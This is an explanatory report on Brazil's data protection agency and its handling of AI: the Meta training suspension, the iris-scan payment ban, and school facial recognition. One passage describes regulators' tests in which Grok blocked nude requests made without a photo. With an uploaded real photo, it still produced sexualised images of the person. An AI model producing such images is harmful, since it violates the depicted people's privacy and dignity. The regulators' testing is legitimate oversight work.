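# Brazil's data protection authority (ANPD) and the regulation of artificial intelligence

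## What is the ANPD, and how much can it do?

The Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD), or National Data Protection Agency, is the federal regulator that enforces Brazil's general data protection law (Law 13,709 of 2018), known by its Portuguese initials, LGPD. The regulator was called the National Data Protection Authority until September 2025, when it became an agency and kept its initials.

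Brazil has no general law on artificial intelligence in force, but companies build and run many AI systems on personal data, and the ANPD has applied the LGPD to those. Its most visible step came in July 2024, when it ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data. A pending bill, PL 2338/2023, would make the ANPD the coordinator of a national system of AI regulation, the SIA. Whether it could do that job depends a good deal on its legal powers and staff size, both of which have changed fast.

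### From the Presidency to an agency

The LGPD dates from 14 August 2018 and took effect on 18 September 2020. It brought together some 40 earlier laws, according to *Brazil Data Privacy Laws*, a compliance guide from Recording Law. It applies to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in Brazil, which matters for AI because most large developers are foreign.

In December 2018 the government created the ANPD, which enforces the LGPD, by provisional measure. This is a decree that has the force of law immediately but lapses unless Congress turns it into a statute, which Congress did in July 2019. The ANPD's first president took office only in November 2020, about seven weeks after the LGPD came into force.

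The ANPD started with few resources of its own, according to its *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026). It sat inside the Presidency of the Republic with 36 appointed posts, and everyone who worked there was on loan from another public institution. Its directors could decide cases without anyone's approval, but the Presidency supplied its whole budget and administration.

In February 2022 a constitutional amendment made data protection a fundamental right (Ortunho, 2025). Later that year Law 14,460 separated the ANPD from the Presidency and made it a legal entity in its own right, though the Presidency still provided its administrative support. In January 2023 a decree linked the ANPD to the Ministry of Justice and Public Security, which took over that support.

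The largest change came on 17 September 2025. That day, Brazil adopted the ECA Digital, a law protecting children and adolescents online, and a decree gave the ANPD the job of enforcing it. Provisional Measure 1,317, issued the same day, turned the ANPD into a regulatory agency, and Congress later converted the measure into Law 15,352 of 25 February 2026. Imprensa Nacional's *Lei nº 15.352, de 25 de fevereiro de 2026* (2026) gives the ANPD functional, technical, decision-making, administrative and financial autonomy, and places it under the same general statute as Brazil's other federal regulatory agencies. The law also converts 797 vacant clerical posts elsewhere in the government into 200 posts for data protection specialists and 18 management posts, at no extra cost.

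The ECA Digital, in force since 17 March 2026, imposes duties on digital platforms concerning parental supervision, age checks, electronic games and advertising. The ANPD's charter, in the Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 12.881, de 18 de março de 2026* (2026), lists protecting the rights of children and adolescents online alongside data protection as the agency's purpose. The agency has to divide its attention between the two, and in December 2025 it rewrote its rule-making agenda to make room for the new duty.

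### The basic terms

Suppose a woman posts a photo of her knee in a brace, under her own name, with a caption about last week's surgery. The company that runs the social network copies her post and millions of others to train an AI model.

Her post is *personal data*, which the LGPD defines as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The remark about surgery is *sensitive data*, a category that covers health, sex life, race or ethnic origin, religion, political opinion, union membership, genetics and biometrics. The company is the *controller* because it decides what happens to the data, and it remains so if it hires a contractor to do the training. To train on her post, it needs a *legal ground*, one of the justifications the LGPD lists for using personal data. These include consent and legitimate interest, which lets a company use data without consent unless people's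 rights and expectations outweigh its own interest. The list for sensitive data is shorter and excludes legitimate interest. A company that uses personal data without a valid ground breaks the law even if nobody is harmed.

People also have rights against the controller, such as access to their data, correction and, under Article 20, review of decisions made solely by automated processing. To make these rights usable, the LGPD provides for a data officer (*encarregado*), who is the contact between the organisation, the people whose data it holds and the ANPD. Most of the agency's sanction cases involve this post.

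### Powers

The ANPD can open an inspection and demand documents, including a written assessment of the risks of a given use of data. Failing to answer is itself an infraction.

If the agency thinks waiting would do damage, it can issue a preventive measure, which is an urgent order to stop or change a practice before it has decided whether the practice was unlawful. It can attach a fine for each day of disobedience. The Meta order was a preventive measure that suspended the company's new privacy policy, as Congresso em Foco reported. This is probably the agency's most useful power, because it takes more than a year to finish a sanction case.

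The ANPD imposes sanctions at the end of a formal case. They include warnings, fines, deletion of the data and a ban on processing. The LGPD caps the fine for each infraction at 2% of the company's or group's revenue in Brazil in the previous year, or R$50 million, whichever is lower. A group with Brazilian revenue of R$1 billion therefore risks up to R$20 million per infraction. For a group with R$10 billion, 2% would be R$200 million, so the R$50 million cap applies, but five infractions could still cost it R$250 million. For the largest companies, the number of infractions the ANPD can prove therefore matters more than the company's size. The ANPD cannot fine public bodies, but it can issue warnings, corrective orders and similar sanctions.

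Law 15,352 added stronger enforcement powers. Specialists in the new data protection career may close premises, shut down equipment, seize goods and call in the police if someone obstructs them. But these powers belong to the holders of those posts, and as of October 2026 the agency had not yet filled them.

The extent of the ANPD's powers over online platforms is disputed. On 12 August 2026 the agency suspended live broadcasts on Discord, a chat platform. Specialists accepted that the ANPD may supervise Discord but thought the decision could be challenged, according to Moraes (2026), in *ANPD tem poder para fiscalizar Discord, mas competências ainda são discutíveis*. In December, Haikal and Becker (2026), in *O caso Discord e o teatro de segurança da ANPD*, questioned the agency's legal competence, the proportionality of the suspension and its effects on competition. Ortunho, the ANPD's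 president, had already responded to the broader complaint that the agency had acquired "superpowers" and was practising censorship. In an interview for Motta (2026), in *Presidente da ANPD rebate ataques por 'superpoderes' e defende cerco às redes*, he attributed the censorship charge to people who oppose the agency's enforcement work, and called the ANPD a body of the state.

### Independence

A data protection regulator has to supervise the government as well as companies, so its independence from the government matters. The ANPD had very little independence at first. It was an office of the Presidency, and President Jair Bolsonaro put military officers on its first board. Waldemar Gonçalves Ortunho Junior, a reserve army colonel, became its president. Queiroz (2026) writes in *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD* that the appointment was controversial from the start because the board's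 job was to protect fundamental rights.

Ortunho's tenure also provides some evidence on the other side. He had an unusual six-year term because the first directors' terms were staggered, and he served about the last four years under Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who had not chosen him. When Lula's government turned the ANPD into an agency, the new law let every sitting director finish the existing term. Fixed terms seem to have protected the directors from a change of government.

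The term ended in November 2026 without a permanent successor. Iagê Zendron Miola, one of the directors, was still signing orders as interim president at the end of the month, as Queiroz reported in *ANPD abre ao mercado comando da área que investiga vazamentos de dados* (2026). The board has five seats, but *Balanço da Agenda Regulatória 2025–2026* (Machado and Vieira, 2026), the agency's review from August, names only four directors, including Ortunho. The president of the Republic nominates directors and the legislature approves them, so the next appointments could change the leadership considerably.

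In September 2026, a new Ministry of Justice initiative strengthened the technology sector's fears that the ministry would weaken the ANPD's role in regulating large platforms, according to *Setor de tecnologia teme esvaziamento da ANPD na regulação das big techs* (Machado da Costa, 2026).

The reply is that agency status has settled the matter in law. The ANPD now has its own assets and financial autonomy, and its directors serve five years instead of four. Rodrigues and Carrara (2026), in *ANPD como agência reguladora marca amadurecimento da proteção de dados*, argue that the change increases its capacity to enforce and makes data protection a permanent public policy. This is a fairly convincing answer to the worry about the Presidency. It does less to address the worry of September 2026 that different arms of the government were competing to write the rules for platforms, because an agency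 that is free to decide its own cases can still lose influence to a ministry that regulates a related area.

Lula then split the ministry into a Ministry of Justice and a Ministry of Public Security through Provisional Measure 1,405 of 3 December 2026, which also moves Abin, the national intelligence agency, to Justice. The measure does not mention the ANPD. Queiroz (2026), in *Lula redesenha o poder sobre a segurança digital*, concludes that the most consistent reading is that the ANPD stays with Justice, which would leave the data protection regulator and the intelligence service linked to the same ministry. Queiroz sees no necessary legal conflict, since the ANPD makes its own decisions, but does see open questions about who supervises the use of personal data in intelligence and policing. The LGPD's ordinary regime does not cover data used exclusively for public security or national defence.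 For such data, the ANPD can do little more than request impact reports and issue opinions and recommendations.

### Staff, cases and rules

The ANPD marked its sixth anniversary in November 2026 with an 85-page report on its own record. According to the main figures, which Queiroz drew from the report, the agency has grown much faster than its output.

The ANPD's staff rose from 50 in 2021 to 412 in October 2026, but 87% of them were either on loan from other public bodies (188) or temporary (171). In 2024 the agency won approval to hire 213 temporary staff for up to five years because it had no permanent workforce. If those contracts run out before it fills the 200 specialist posts, its staff could shrink. Palhares and Villela (2026), in *Cronologia*, see the growth more favorably, as a guarantee that the agency can exercise its new powers with legal certainty.

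The ANPD also has difficulty securing expertise. Queiroz reported in *ANPD paga R$ 82,8 mil por consultoria* (2026) that the agency has paid for five outside consultancies, at R$82,846.72 each, on subjects at the core of its work, including AI. In December it opened the job of running its data-breach unit to private-sector candidates at R$14,419.69 a month, which Queiroz estimates is about 50% below the going rate for an information security manager.

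Between November 2020 and October 2026 the ANPD opened 36 sanction cases and finished eight. Of the 36, 21 came from a single check of whether 56 public bodies and companies had named a data officer and given people a way to reach them. Those 21 cases were against organizations that did not answer the agency's requests. In late June 2026 the ANPD was still considering whether to open them, according to TeleSíntese's *ANPD avalia abrir processos sancionadores contra 21 entidades* (2026), so by October they were about four months old at most. If none of them had closed, the agency had finished eight of the other 15, which is a less alarming ratio, but those 15 were the only sanction cases it had opened about anything else in six years.

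The cases the ANPD does finish take a long time. According to its annual report, the average time from formal charge to first decision was 474 days for the three cases decided in 2023 and 609 days for the six decided in 2024, against a baseline of 288 days. Those nine decisions exceed the total of eight finished cases by October 2026. The annual report counts first decisions, which are open to appeal, while the later figure may count only cases that are closed for good. The ANPD decided no cases in 2025, though the law firm Lefosse reports that by November the agency had opened three times as many supervisory proceedings as in all of 2024.

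Rule-making has also been slow. Of the 19 items on the agenda for 2025 and 2026, two had closed by October 2026, 16 were in progress and one had not begun. The unfinished items include biometric data, anonymisation, data sharing between public bodies and AI. The LGPD already applies to all these, but without detailed rules companies have to guess what the agency will accept.

### Correcting before punishing

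The ANPD's enforcement model puts guidance, prevention and correction ahead of penalties, on the view that a company that corrects its practices achieves the law's purpose sooner and without litigation. The agency would therefore object to being judged by its number of sanctions. The check on data officers gives its approach some support. Of the 56 organisations, 27 complied fully and eight received notices to correct problems, so close to half complied without any sanction case. However, naming a contact person takes little effort, so we can infer little from this result about what a company will do when compliance means giving up valuable data. Queiroz argues that the model needs indicators of how many organisations have actually changed their conduct.

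For years there was also little evidence of what would happen to those who refused. The law firm TozziniFreire tallied the ANPD's early enforcement and found a single fine, of R$14,400, on a private company. The other sanctions were against public bodies, including the Ministry of Health.

On 25 August 2026 the ANPD (2026) announced a fine of R$153.7 million on ByteDance, TikTok's owner, more than ten thousand times the earlier fine. The total could exceed R$50 million because the agency found five infractions. TikTok had processed children's and adolescents' data without a valid legal ground in two settings, when they opened the feed without an account and when they registered for one. In each setting it had also failed to take adequate steps to prevent this, and across both it could not show that its safeguards worked. The agency ordered the company to delete the data it had collected unlawfully.

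The punishment still includes corrective measures. ByteDance committed to a compliance plan under which accounts of users under 16 automatically get the strictest privacy settings, and only a parent or guardian can authorise changes to them. In Brazil, the feed that people can use without an account loses all advertising and is limited to 12 hours of use and to content suitable for all ages.

The ANPD can order a very large foreign platform to change its product as well as pay. It acted slowly in this case, nearly two years or more after its inspectors set out their findings in a 2024 technical note. ByteDance had ten working days to appeal to the board. In the six-year report, the agency said it was still checking whether the company had carried out the corrective orders, and did not say whether the company had paid.

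## Why did the ANPD stop Meta's AI training, and why did it let it resume?

The ANPD acted much faster against Meta than it later did against TikTok. It stopped Meta's AI training on 2 July 2024, six days after the company's new privacy policy took effect. It let the training resume 59 days later, after Meta agreed to tell users about it and make it easier to refuse. The ANPD postponed deciding whether the training was lawful and does not appear to have decided since.

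### The new policy and the order

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, changed its privacy policy worldwide in mid-2024. Lima and Augustini date the change to 22 May in *O caso ANPD v. Meta*, and it took effect on 26 June. The new policy let Meta train generative AI, which produces text and images, on people's public posts, photos and captions. Private messages with friends and family were exempt. Meta also trained on material from the open web and data licensed from other companies, so the training data could include information about people without a Meta account. Meta gave the example of a public blog post that includes its author's name and contact details.

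On 26 June the Brazilian consumer association Idec complained to the ANPD, the national consumer secretariat and the competition authority. In the complaint, *Utilização compulsória de dados de consumidores para treinamento de inteligência artificial* (2024), Idec asked for an investigation and argued that Meta had no legal ground for the training and had not told Brazilians about it.

The ANPD issued its order, Decision 20/2024, on 2 July. The reasoning came from Vote 11/2024, a written opinion by Miriam Wimmer, the director in charge of the case. According to Campos Thomaz's *ANPD orders precautionary suspension of processing of personal data* (2024), the order suspended the part of Meta's privacy policy on training generative AI and required Meta to stop using personal data for that purpose in all its products, including the data of people who do not use them. The second measure was necessary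 because suspending the policy alone might have let Meta continue training without saying so.

Meta had five working days to certify that it had stopped. The fine for disobedience was R$50,000 a day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*. Ignoring the order for the full 59 days would have cost Meta about R$3 million, very little for a company of its size. Publicity and the risk of a sanction case probably put more pressure on Meta than the fine.

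Accounts differ on what prompted the ANPD to act. Idec says its complaint led to the order. According to *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil*, an analysis of the decisions by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the ANPD opened the inspection on its own initiative. Both may be partly right. According to Idec's complaint, the ANPD had told the fact-checking site Aos Fatos on 19 June that it would question Meta about the lack of notice to Brazilians, so the regulator was already interested. But in a later technical note on the inspection, the ANPD (2025) confirmed that it had received the complaint. Its inspectors had also asked the agency's lawyers whether an organisation could take part in an inspection that arose from its own complaint, which gives Idec's account some support.

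### Why legitimate interest probably failed

Meta relied on legitimate interest as its legal ground for the training. According to Idec, the test for legitimate interest requires a balancing of interests, a lawful and specific purpose, no more data than that purpose needs, and safeguards. Wimmer found "strong indications" that Meta's training did not qualify. This fell short of a ruling that Meta broke the law, but it was enough for a preventive measure.

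One problem was sensitive data, which the LGPD does not allow companies to process on the basis of legitimate interest. Wimmer reasoned that photos, recordings, videos and text can reveal a person's politics, religion or sex life. To train on the post about knee surgery, Meta would need the woman's consent or one of a few other justifications, such as a legal obligation or the protection of someone's life. None of the others obviously covers training a commercial AI model.

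This argument also applies to other companies that train on millions of posts, since they can hardly keep out every remark about illness or religion. If the ANPD adopted Wimmer's reasoning in a final ruling, legitimate interest would be nearly useless as a legal ground for training on social media posts. The LGPD's list of grounds for processing sensitive data contains no general exception for developers who want to learn patterns of language and have no interest in any one person's health.

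Wimmer also thought that the ground would fail for ordinary data, because users could not reasonably have expected Meta to train AI on their posts. They had posted mainly to keep in touch with friends and family, often years earlier. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the decision leaves open whether it matters if public data comes from Meta's own platforms or from elsewhere on the web. That gap is important for other AI developers, many of which have no social network and collect their data from the open web.

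Idec made a related argument about fairness, saying that Meta was taking Brazilian users' data and giving nothing back, because generative AI was not available to them. This was somewhat overstated, since Meta already had generative AI tools in Brazil, which it withdrew a few weeks later.

Meta's purpose was also at issue. Idec argued that training is only a means, and that Meta had not explained what the models were for or how they related to the services people were using. Wimmer likewise found signs that Meta had not met the LGPD's principles of purpose and necessity. Lima and Augustini report that she considered Meta's assessment of its legitimate interest insufficient, broad and vague. If a company describes its aim only as developing and improving AI, it is hard to judge whether it uses more data than it needs.

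### Notice and the right to object

A company that relies on legitimate interest has to be open about it, because people cannot object to something they have not heard of. Meta had told its European users about the change by email and in-app notifications, but it sent Brazilians nothing. They could learn of the change only from the news or Meta's privacy pages. The ANPD's inspectors thought this widened the gap between what the company knew and what the public knew, especially for people who did not use its products.

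Idec added an argument from consumer law. Brazilian courts treat a free online service as a consumer relationship if the company profits from it indirectly, and under the consumer code, terms do not bind consumers who had no chance to learn of them beforehand. The ANPD decided the case on data protection grounds.

Brazilians who did know about the training had to take eight steps to object. According to Lima and Augustini, an Instagram user had to open the profile menu, scroll down to "About", choose the privacy policy, open a second menu and select "other policies and articles". The user then had to find the page on generative AI, find the link to the right to object in that page's text, and fill in a form giving reasons. European users got a direct link and needed three clicks.

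The comparison weakened Meta's position considerably, because the company had already built the shorter route but had not offered it in Brazil. The ANPD had also warned Meta in 2021, when it reviewed a change to WhatsApp's privacy policy and recommended that the policy itself prominently display the information people need to exercise their rights. *Decisão da ANPD contra Meta é acertada* (2024), a statement from the digital rights group Data Privacy Brasil, praised the ANPD for recognising that a long series of steps can itself limit a right.

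### Children's data

The LGPD requires any use of children's and adolescents' data to serve their best interests. Wimmer found that Meta had not explained how AI training would benefit them and had shown no measures to reduce the risks.

Lawyers disagree about what the law requires for children's data. Lima and Augustini read it as requiring specific consent from a parent or guardian, which Meta had not shown it had. The Future of Privacy Forum says a company may rely on legitimate interest if it documents a balancing test. The company must state what it considers the child's best interest to be, how it weighed that against its own interest, and why the use does not have a disproportionate effect or create excessive risk. The second reading is the better guide to what the ANPD would accept because it follows the agency's own guidance on legitimate interest, but Meta's policy fell short under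 both.

Lima and Augustini also raise the problem of parents who post photos and stories about their children. Much of the data about children on Facebook and Instagram is therefore in adults' accounts, which made that data harder to exclude later.

### Why the ANPD did not wait

The ANPD's inspection unit proposed the suspension as a preventive measure, and the board adopted it to avoid serious or irreparable harm during the inspection. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the ANPD also cited the difficulty of the legal question, the technical complexity of the subject and the public's limited knowledge compared with Meta's.

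There is a fairly strong case for acting early on AI training, because a company can delete a post from a database but cannot easily remove what a trained model has learned from it. Meta could have trained several models before a sanction case reached a decision, and if the ANPD then found the training unlawful, there might have been no practical way to undo it. Meta would have lost some time if the ANPD stopped the training and later found it lawful.

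The argument is weaker for data that Meta had already used. Idec quoted a passage of the privacy policy and read it as an admission that Meta was already training on personal data. If that reading is correct, the order could prevent further use but did not affect existing models.

### Meta's response

Meta said it was disappointed. In the statement published by Rede Onda Digital, it argued that other companies also train AI, that it was more transparent than many of them, and that its approach complied with Brazilian law. It also promised to keep working with the ANPD on the agency's questions.

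Under the LGPD, a company can't defend a practice by showing that others do the same, but Meta had a point about consistency. Wimmer's reasoning on sensitive data and expectations would apply to anyone who trains on Brazilians' public posts, while the order bound only Meta. However, the ANPD could point to facts particular to Meta, such as the eight steps and its failure to send Brazilians the notice it had sent Europeans.

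Meta then asked the ANPD to lift the suspension or, failing that, to give it more time to prove that it had stopped. On 10 July the board refused to lift the suspension, following a vote by Director Joacil Rael. Meta had described measures it intended to take but had given no dates or evidence that any were in place. The board gave Meta five more working days because it accepted that Meta could not technically confirm a full stop by the original deadline. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the board did not explain in its decision why this was unfeasible.

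Cyprus Mail's *Meta to inform Brazilians how it uses their personal data* (2024) reports that Meta also suspended generative AI tools in Brazil that July. This went further than the order, which covered training on personal data and did not forbid Meta to offer AI products. Meta may have been cautious about its legal position or wanted to show Brazilians what they could lose because of the order. Either way, users lost features while the dispute lasted.

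### The compliance plan

On 30 August 2024 the board accepted Meta's compliance plan and lifted the suspension, except for the data of people under 18. Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps at least 30 days before the new processing began, and to explain the training more clearly in its privacy policy and in banners. It also agreed to link to a simpler objection form, which people without an account could use too.

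Under the plan, Meta would also pseudonymise data before training, replacing names and similar details so that the data no longer pointed directly to a person. It would take security measures to stop anyone from working out who the people were.

Cyprus Mail reported that Meta started sending the notices on Tuesday 3 September. Because of the 30-day wait, training under the plan could not begin before early October.

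The ANPD let Meta resume because it thought the plan removed the immediate risk of harm that had justified the suspension. This is reasonable for notice and objection, since Brazilians now got a message similar to the one Europeans had received and could object in fewer clicks. Notice also partly addresses the problem of expectations. It cannot change what someone expected when they posted a photo in 2014, but it gives them a chance to object before Meta uses it.

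The plan did much less about sensitive data. Removing the name from the post about knee surgery makes the woman harder to identify, but the post still describes her health, and Meta still needed a legal ground to process it. In July Wimmer had said that legitimate interest probably could not be that ground. In August the ANPD let Meta rely on it again and resume training, but it did not withdraw the objection and said the issue needed further examination in the inspection.

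Tonin, Cella and Stafforti (2024), in *A ANPD e a Governança em Rede*, treat the case as a regulatory landmark and describe the ANPD as both a regulator and a mediator between innovation and the law. That description fits what the agency did in August. It used the suspension to bargain for better conduct and got results in two months that a sanction case would have taken far longer to produce. In doing so, however, it gave up most of its leverage before settling the hardest legal question.

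### The pause in the European Union

Meta told users in the European Union and the United Kingdom about its plans on 4 June 2024. Noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained to 11 national authorities, objecting to the use of legitimate interest, the lack of a specific purpose and the obstacles to opting out. On 14 June Meta paused the plan in the EU after the Irish Data Protection Commission opposed it. The company called this a step backwards for European innovation.

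The EU pause involved no formal order like Brazil's, but it lasted much longer. It ended about ten months after it began, in April 2025, when Meta was cleared to train on EU users' data, according to Dataconomy's *Meta recebeu a luz verde para treinar a IA* (2025). When the pause began, Europeans had already received individual notices and could reach the objection form in three clicks, so these measures had not been enough to satisfy regulators there. Similar measures did much to persuade the ANPD to lift its suspension in Brazil.

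### What the ANPD left undecided

The compliance plan kept the opt-out system. Meta may use the data of people who ignore, miss or do not understand the notice, which it could not do under a consent rule. Facebook has 102 million active users in Brazil, so the choice of default affects many people. Companies that rely on legitimate interest normally offer an opt-out, so the ANPD did not have to demand consent if that legal ground was valid. The agency had postponed deciding whether it was.

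Non-users are worse off. They can fill in the objection form, but Meta's email and in-app notices to users will not reach them. Someone whose name appears on a public web page has to find out about the training independently and then look for the form.

The ANPD also did not say what should happen to any data Meta had already used. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it is unclear whether Meta had trained on Brazilians' public accounts before the suspension, and what would happen to that data if it had. As far as published reports show, the August decision did not require Meta to delete or retrain any model.

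The ban on using minors' data continued. Meta committed to suspending the use of data from the accounts of users under 18 and said it would go on discussing with the ANPD whether such use was legitimate, according to the Forum on Information and Democracy's *Data protection authorities and AI* (2024). The decision did not specify how Meta would keep minors' data out of its AI training, and a rule based on accounts does not obviously cover a child's photo in a parent's account or a child who gave a false age.

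The inspection was apparently still open in March 2025, when the ANPD's technical note dealt with requests to take part from Idec and Instituto Alana, a children's rights organisation. The inspectors proposed to let such groups contribute, even if they had filed the original complaint, but they would normally get only one submission and see only the public documents. This would make it hard for them to test Meta's technical claims, since much of the evidence about how a company trains its models is likely to be a trade secret.

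There is no sign that the ANPD has ruled on the merits since then. It decided no sanction cases in 2025, and the large fine it issued in 2026 was against TikTok's owner in an unrelated case. Data Privacy Brasil called the July 2024 order an important precedent. The order does show that the ANPD is willing to stop AI training quickly, but it gives only a provisional opinion on whether a company may train AI on personal data without consent, and the agency did not enforce that opinion after August 2024.

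A Brazilian court has since restricted Meta's AI training in a separate dispute. Pires (2026), in *Liminar impede Meta de coletar dados de sites jornalísticos*, reported in November 2026 that an injunction barred the company from collecting data from news sites to train AI. The injunction also suspended a clause in Meta's standard contract that made authorising this collection a condition of keeping a social media account. Because the injunction concerns news sites' material, it does not decide whether legitimate interest covers ordinary users' posts.

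## What else has the ANPD done about AI under existing law?

Since the Meta order, the ANPD has stopped a company from paying people for iris scans and suspended facial recognition in a state's schools. Its inspectors have also examined sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. The agency has moved more slowly on general rules. Brazilians can ask for a review of an automated decision about them, but the ANPD has not finished the AI rule that could settle what the review must involve.

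### Payment for iris scans

Tools for Humanity, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, runs the World project, formerly Worldcoin. The company scans people's irises and gives each person a World ID, a digital credential for proving online that they are human and not an AI program. In Brazil it paid people in its own cryptocurrency. State prosecutors cited by Gonçalves (2026), in *MP processa empresa de escaneamento de irís por práticas abusivas*, say more than 400,000 people in the city of São Paulo had their irises scanned, for R$300 to R$700 each. That is about a fifth to almost half of the 2025 monthly minimum wage of R$1,518.

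The ANPD opened an inspection of Tools for Humanity in November 2024 and ordered the company on 23 January 2025 to stop paying people for iris scans. The ban started two days later, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Brazil bans Sam Altman's Tools for Humanity from paying for iris scans* (2025). The company could still scan irises if it did not pay for the scans.

An iris scan is biometric and therefore sensitive data. Tools for Humanity relied on consent, which under the LGPD must be free, informed and unambiguous. Miriam Wimmer, the director who had also written the opinion against Meta, thought that paying people for scans undermined the first two conditions. Another director, Sabbat (2025), quotes her reasoning in *Voto nº 19/2025/DIR-AS/CD*. Wimmer argued that money was often the main or only reason people agreed, and that someone with urgent bills may feel compelled to accept. Many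 people also seemed not to know that they were helping to build a global identity system, which strengthened her view that they had agreed for the money. Sabbat added that the company had concentrated its scanning sites in outlying districts and places with many low-income passers-by.

One can object that people take jobs and sell belongings because they need money, and the law still treats their agreement as free. If any payment invalidated consent, a shop could not offer a discount in exchange for a customer's details. The ANPD's answer depends on the type of data. The law protects biometrics more strictly, and the inspectors considered the processing irreversible. That is a good reason for caution with irises, but it leaves open whether a small payment, or a payment to people who are not poor, would be acceptable.

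Tools for Humanity appealed on 27 January, and the head of inspection suspended the order until the board could decide. On 10 February all four directors rejected the appeal, according to ANPD's *Ata de Circuito Deliberativo nº 3/2025* (2025). They also refused the company's request for more time.

In March the company announced that it would resume on the 25th. Staff at the scanning sites would stop discussing the payment, and users would have to install a separate mini-app to claim it, in instalments that depended on their use of the service. The company would also change its legal ground from consent to preventing fraud and protecting the person's security when an electronic system checks their identity.

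The board refused again on 24 March. Miola (2025), in *Voto nº 11/2025/DIR-IM/CD*, wrote that the order had required the company to stop the payments, and the new arrangement only put some distance between the payment and the scan. He also rejected the change of legal ground. A company may change its ground only if the circumstances of the processing have really changed, and here the data, the operations and the purpose were all the same. The only new circumstance was the ANPD's own order. The company had also told the agency that consent was the ground that protected people best. The other three directors agreed, according to the minutes of the vote, ANPD's *Ata de Circuito Deliberativo nº 10/2025* (2025).

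This part of the decision could matter to AI developers generally. If a developer relies on consent to train a model and the ANPD decides the consent is defective, the developer will find it hard to switch to a more convenient legal basis.

The board also set a fine of R$50,000 for each day of resumed payments by the company. At that rate, reaching the limit of R$50 million per infraction would take 1,000 days, but Miola noted that the board could raise the daily amount.

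The ANPD's staff disagreed with the board about the next proposal from Tools for Humanity, which had by then stopped operating in Brazil. In May 2025 the company proposed paying people only for referrals. A user would have an iris scanned without payment, wait 24 hours, and then send invitation codes to friends. If a friend had a scan, the user would receive cryptocurrency. The inspectors concluded that this complied with the order because it removed the direct link between payment and scan.

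Sabbat disagreed because each payment would still depend on the company collecting someone's biometric data. He seems to have been right, since only people with a verified World ID could send invitations, and they still had to be scanned before they could start earning money. The board refused this proposal too, on 6 August 2025 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Board of Directors of the National Data Protection Authority upheld order*.

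None of these votes settled whether the company's processing was lawful. Miola stressed that the ANPD might still find the consent valid, and Sabbat sent the case back to the inspectors to study, among other things, how well the company anonymised the data. In July 2026 the São Paulo prosecutors sued for R$240 million. Gonçalves reports that the suit also names Amazon's cloud business in Brazil and that Tools for Humanity denies irregularities in its handling of the data. A court could rule on the practice before the ANPD does.

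### Sexualised images made with Grok

In January 2026 the ANPD received complaints that people were using Grok to turn ordinary photos of women and children into sexualised images. The complaints came from the federal deputy Erika Hilton, the consumer association Idec, the children's rights group Instituto Alana and the digital policy secretariat of the Presidency.

The inspectors had already begun their own tests, which the ANPD (2026) describes in a technical note of 20 January. Between 9 and 16 January they used free versions of the tool on two websites, with photos of a member of their own staff and none of children. When they asked for a nude image of a particular person without supplying a photo, Grok produced a blurred image, blocked the download and would not remove the blur. When they uploaded real photos, it changed the person's clothes and added an intimate, sexualised setting.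 The safeguards therefore failed in the case the complaints were about.

The tests were small, and the inspectors did not run them inside X, where the images would spread. But the results were consistent with press reports that people could still make such images with Grok and post them on X after the company announced restrictions.

The inspectors argued that a synthetic image of an identifiable person is personal data and that generating it is processing, which requires a legal ground. They argued that X had none, because people don't post photos of themselves so that strangers can generate undressed images of them. The same reasoning applies to people who have never used X.

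X's own rules had banned non-consensual nudity and the sexual exploitation of minors, including computer-generated images, since 2019 and 2020. The inspectors thought these rules gave users a legitimate expectation that X's own tool would not produce such material. They also rejected the idea that only the person typing the request was responsible, because X had deliberately built Grok into its platform. App stores rated the Grok app as suitable from age 12.

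This argument extends the LGPD well beyond the training data at issue in the Meta case, to the output of any image generator that can depict a real person. Taken literally, it also covers an AI-made caricature of a politician. However, the LGPD exempts processing done exclusively for journalistic or artistic purposes, which would protect some of these images, and the inspectors proposed restricting only sexualised ones.

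They recommended a formal inspection and, if possible, joint action with other public bodies. If that proved impossible, they said, the ANPD should order X to block the images immediately in every version of Grok. A separate inspection, opened in 2024, covers X's use of its users' data to train Grok. In that case, X told the ANPD that its security team rated the overall risks as minimal, but the safeguards it described covered only text.

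### Monitoring apps that make intimate images

In May 2026 the government issued two decrees for the ANPD to enforce, giving it a more direct basis for acting on such images than data protection law alone. Decree 12,975 sets out the duties of online platforms, including a duty of care over criminal content. Decree 12,976 concerns violence against women online and forbids using AI to create or alter intimate content of another person.

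The ANPD's first step was to collect information. In one exercise, it planned to ask 11 companies, including Meta, Google, TikTok, X, Telegram and Discord, how they moderate content, handle complaints and manage risks under the two decrees and the ECA Digital (ANPD, 2026).

The other exercise covers AI tools and the app stores that distribute them. The ANPD (2026) plans to start with information from Derechos Digitales, a digital rights organisation, and check which risky apps are still available in Brazil. It will ask Google and Apple how often Brazilians downloaded each app from their stores between April and July 2026 and who is behind it. It will then select enough apps to cover at least 95% of the downloads and send their developers questions to answer with "yes" or "no" and a short justification where possible.

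Going through the app stores makes sense because some of these apps exist only to make illegal images. Their developers are unlikely to answer a regulator's letters, but Apple and Google can remove the apps. The approach is weaker for tools used through a website, as Grok was in the ANPD's tests, because download figures don't count them. The agency will also learn little from developers' short answers about whether a safeguard works unless it tests the safeguard, as it did with Grok.

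The board had scheduled both exercises for June and July, but the operational plans, signed on 20 August, moved them to August through November. Companies that do not reply may face a sanction case.

### Facial recognition in Paraná's schools

The southern state of Paraná used facial recognition to take attendance in its public schools. Schools registered each student with three photos. Teachers then photographed the class, and software compared the faces with the registered photos and marked who was present. In 2021 the project covered 2,136 schools and about a million students, according to *Paraná pode ser punido pela ANPD em meio à privatização da Celepar* (Queiroz, 2026). The state made the system permanent in 2023 and gave the ANPD no updated figures for the period after that.

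The case began with a complaint from a member of the public. The state did not send the documents the ANPD first asked for, and the agency opened an inspection in December 2024. It sent questions in January 2025, received partial answers, asked again in March and got the rest in July, according to its technical note on the case (ANPD, 2026).

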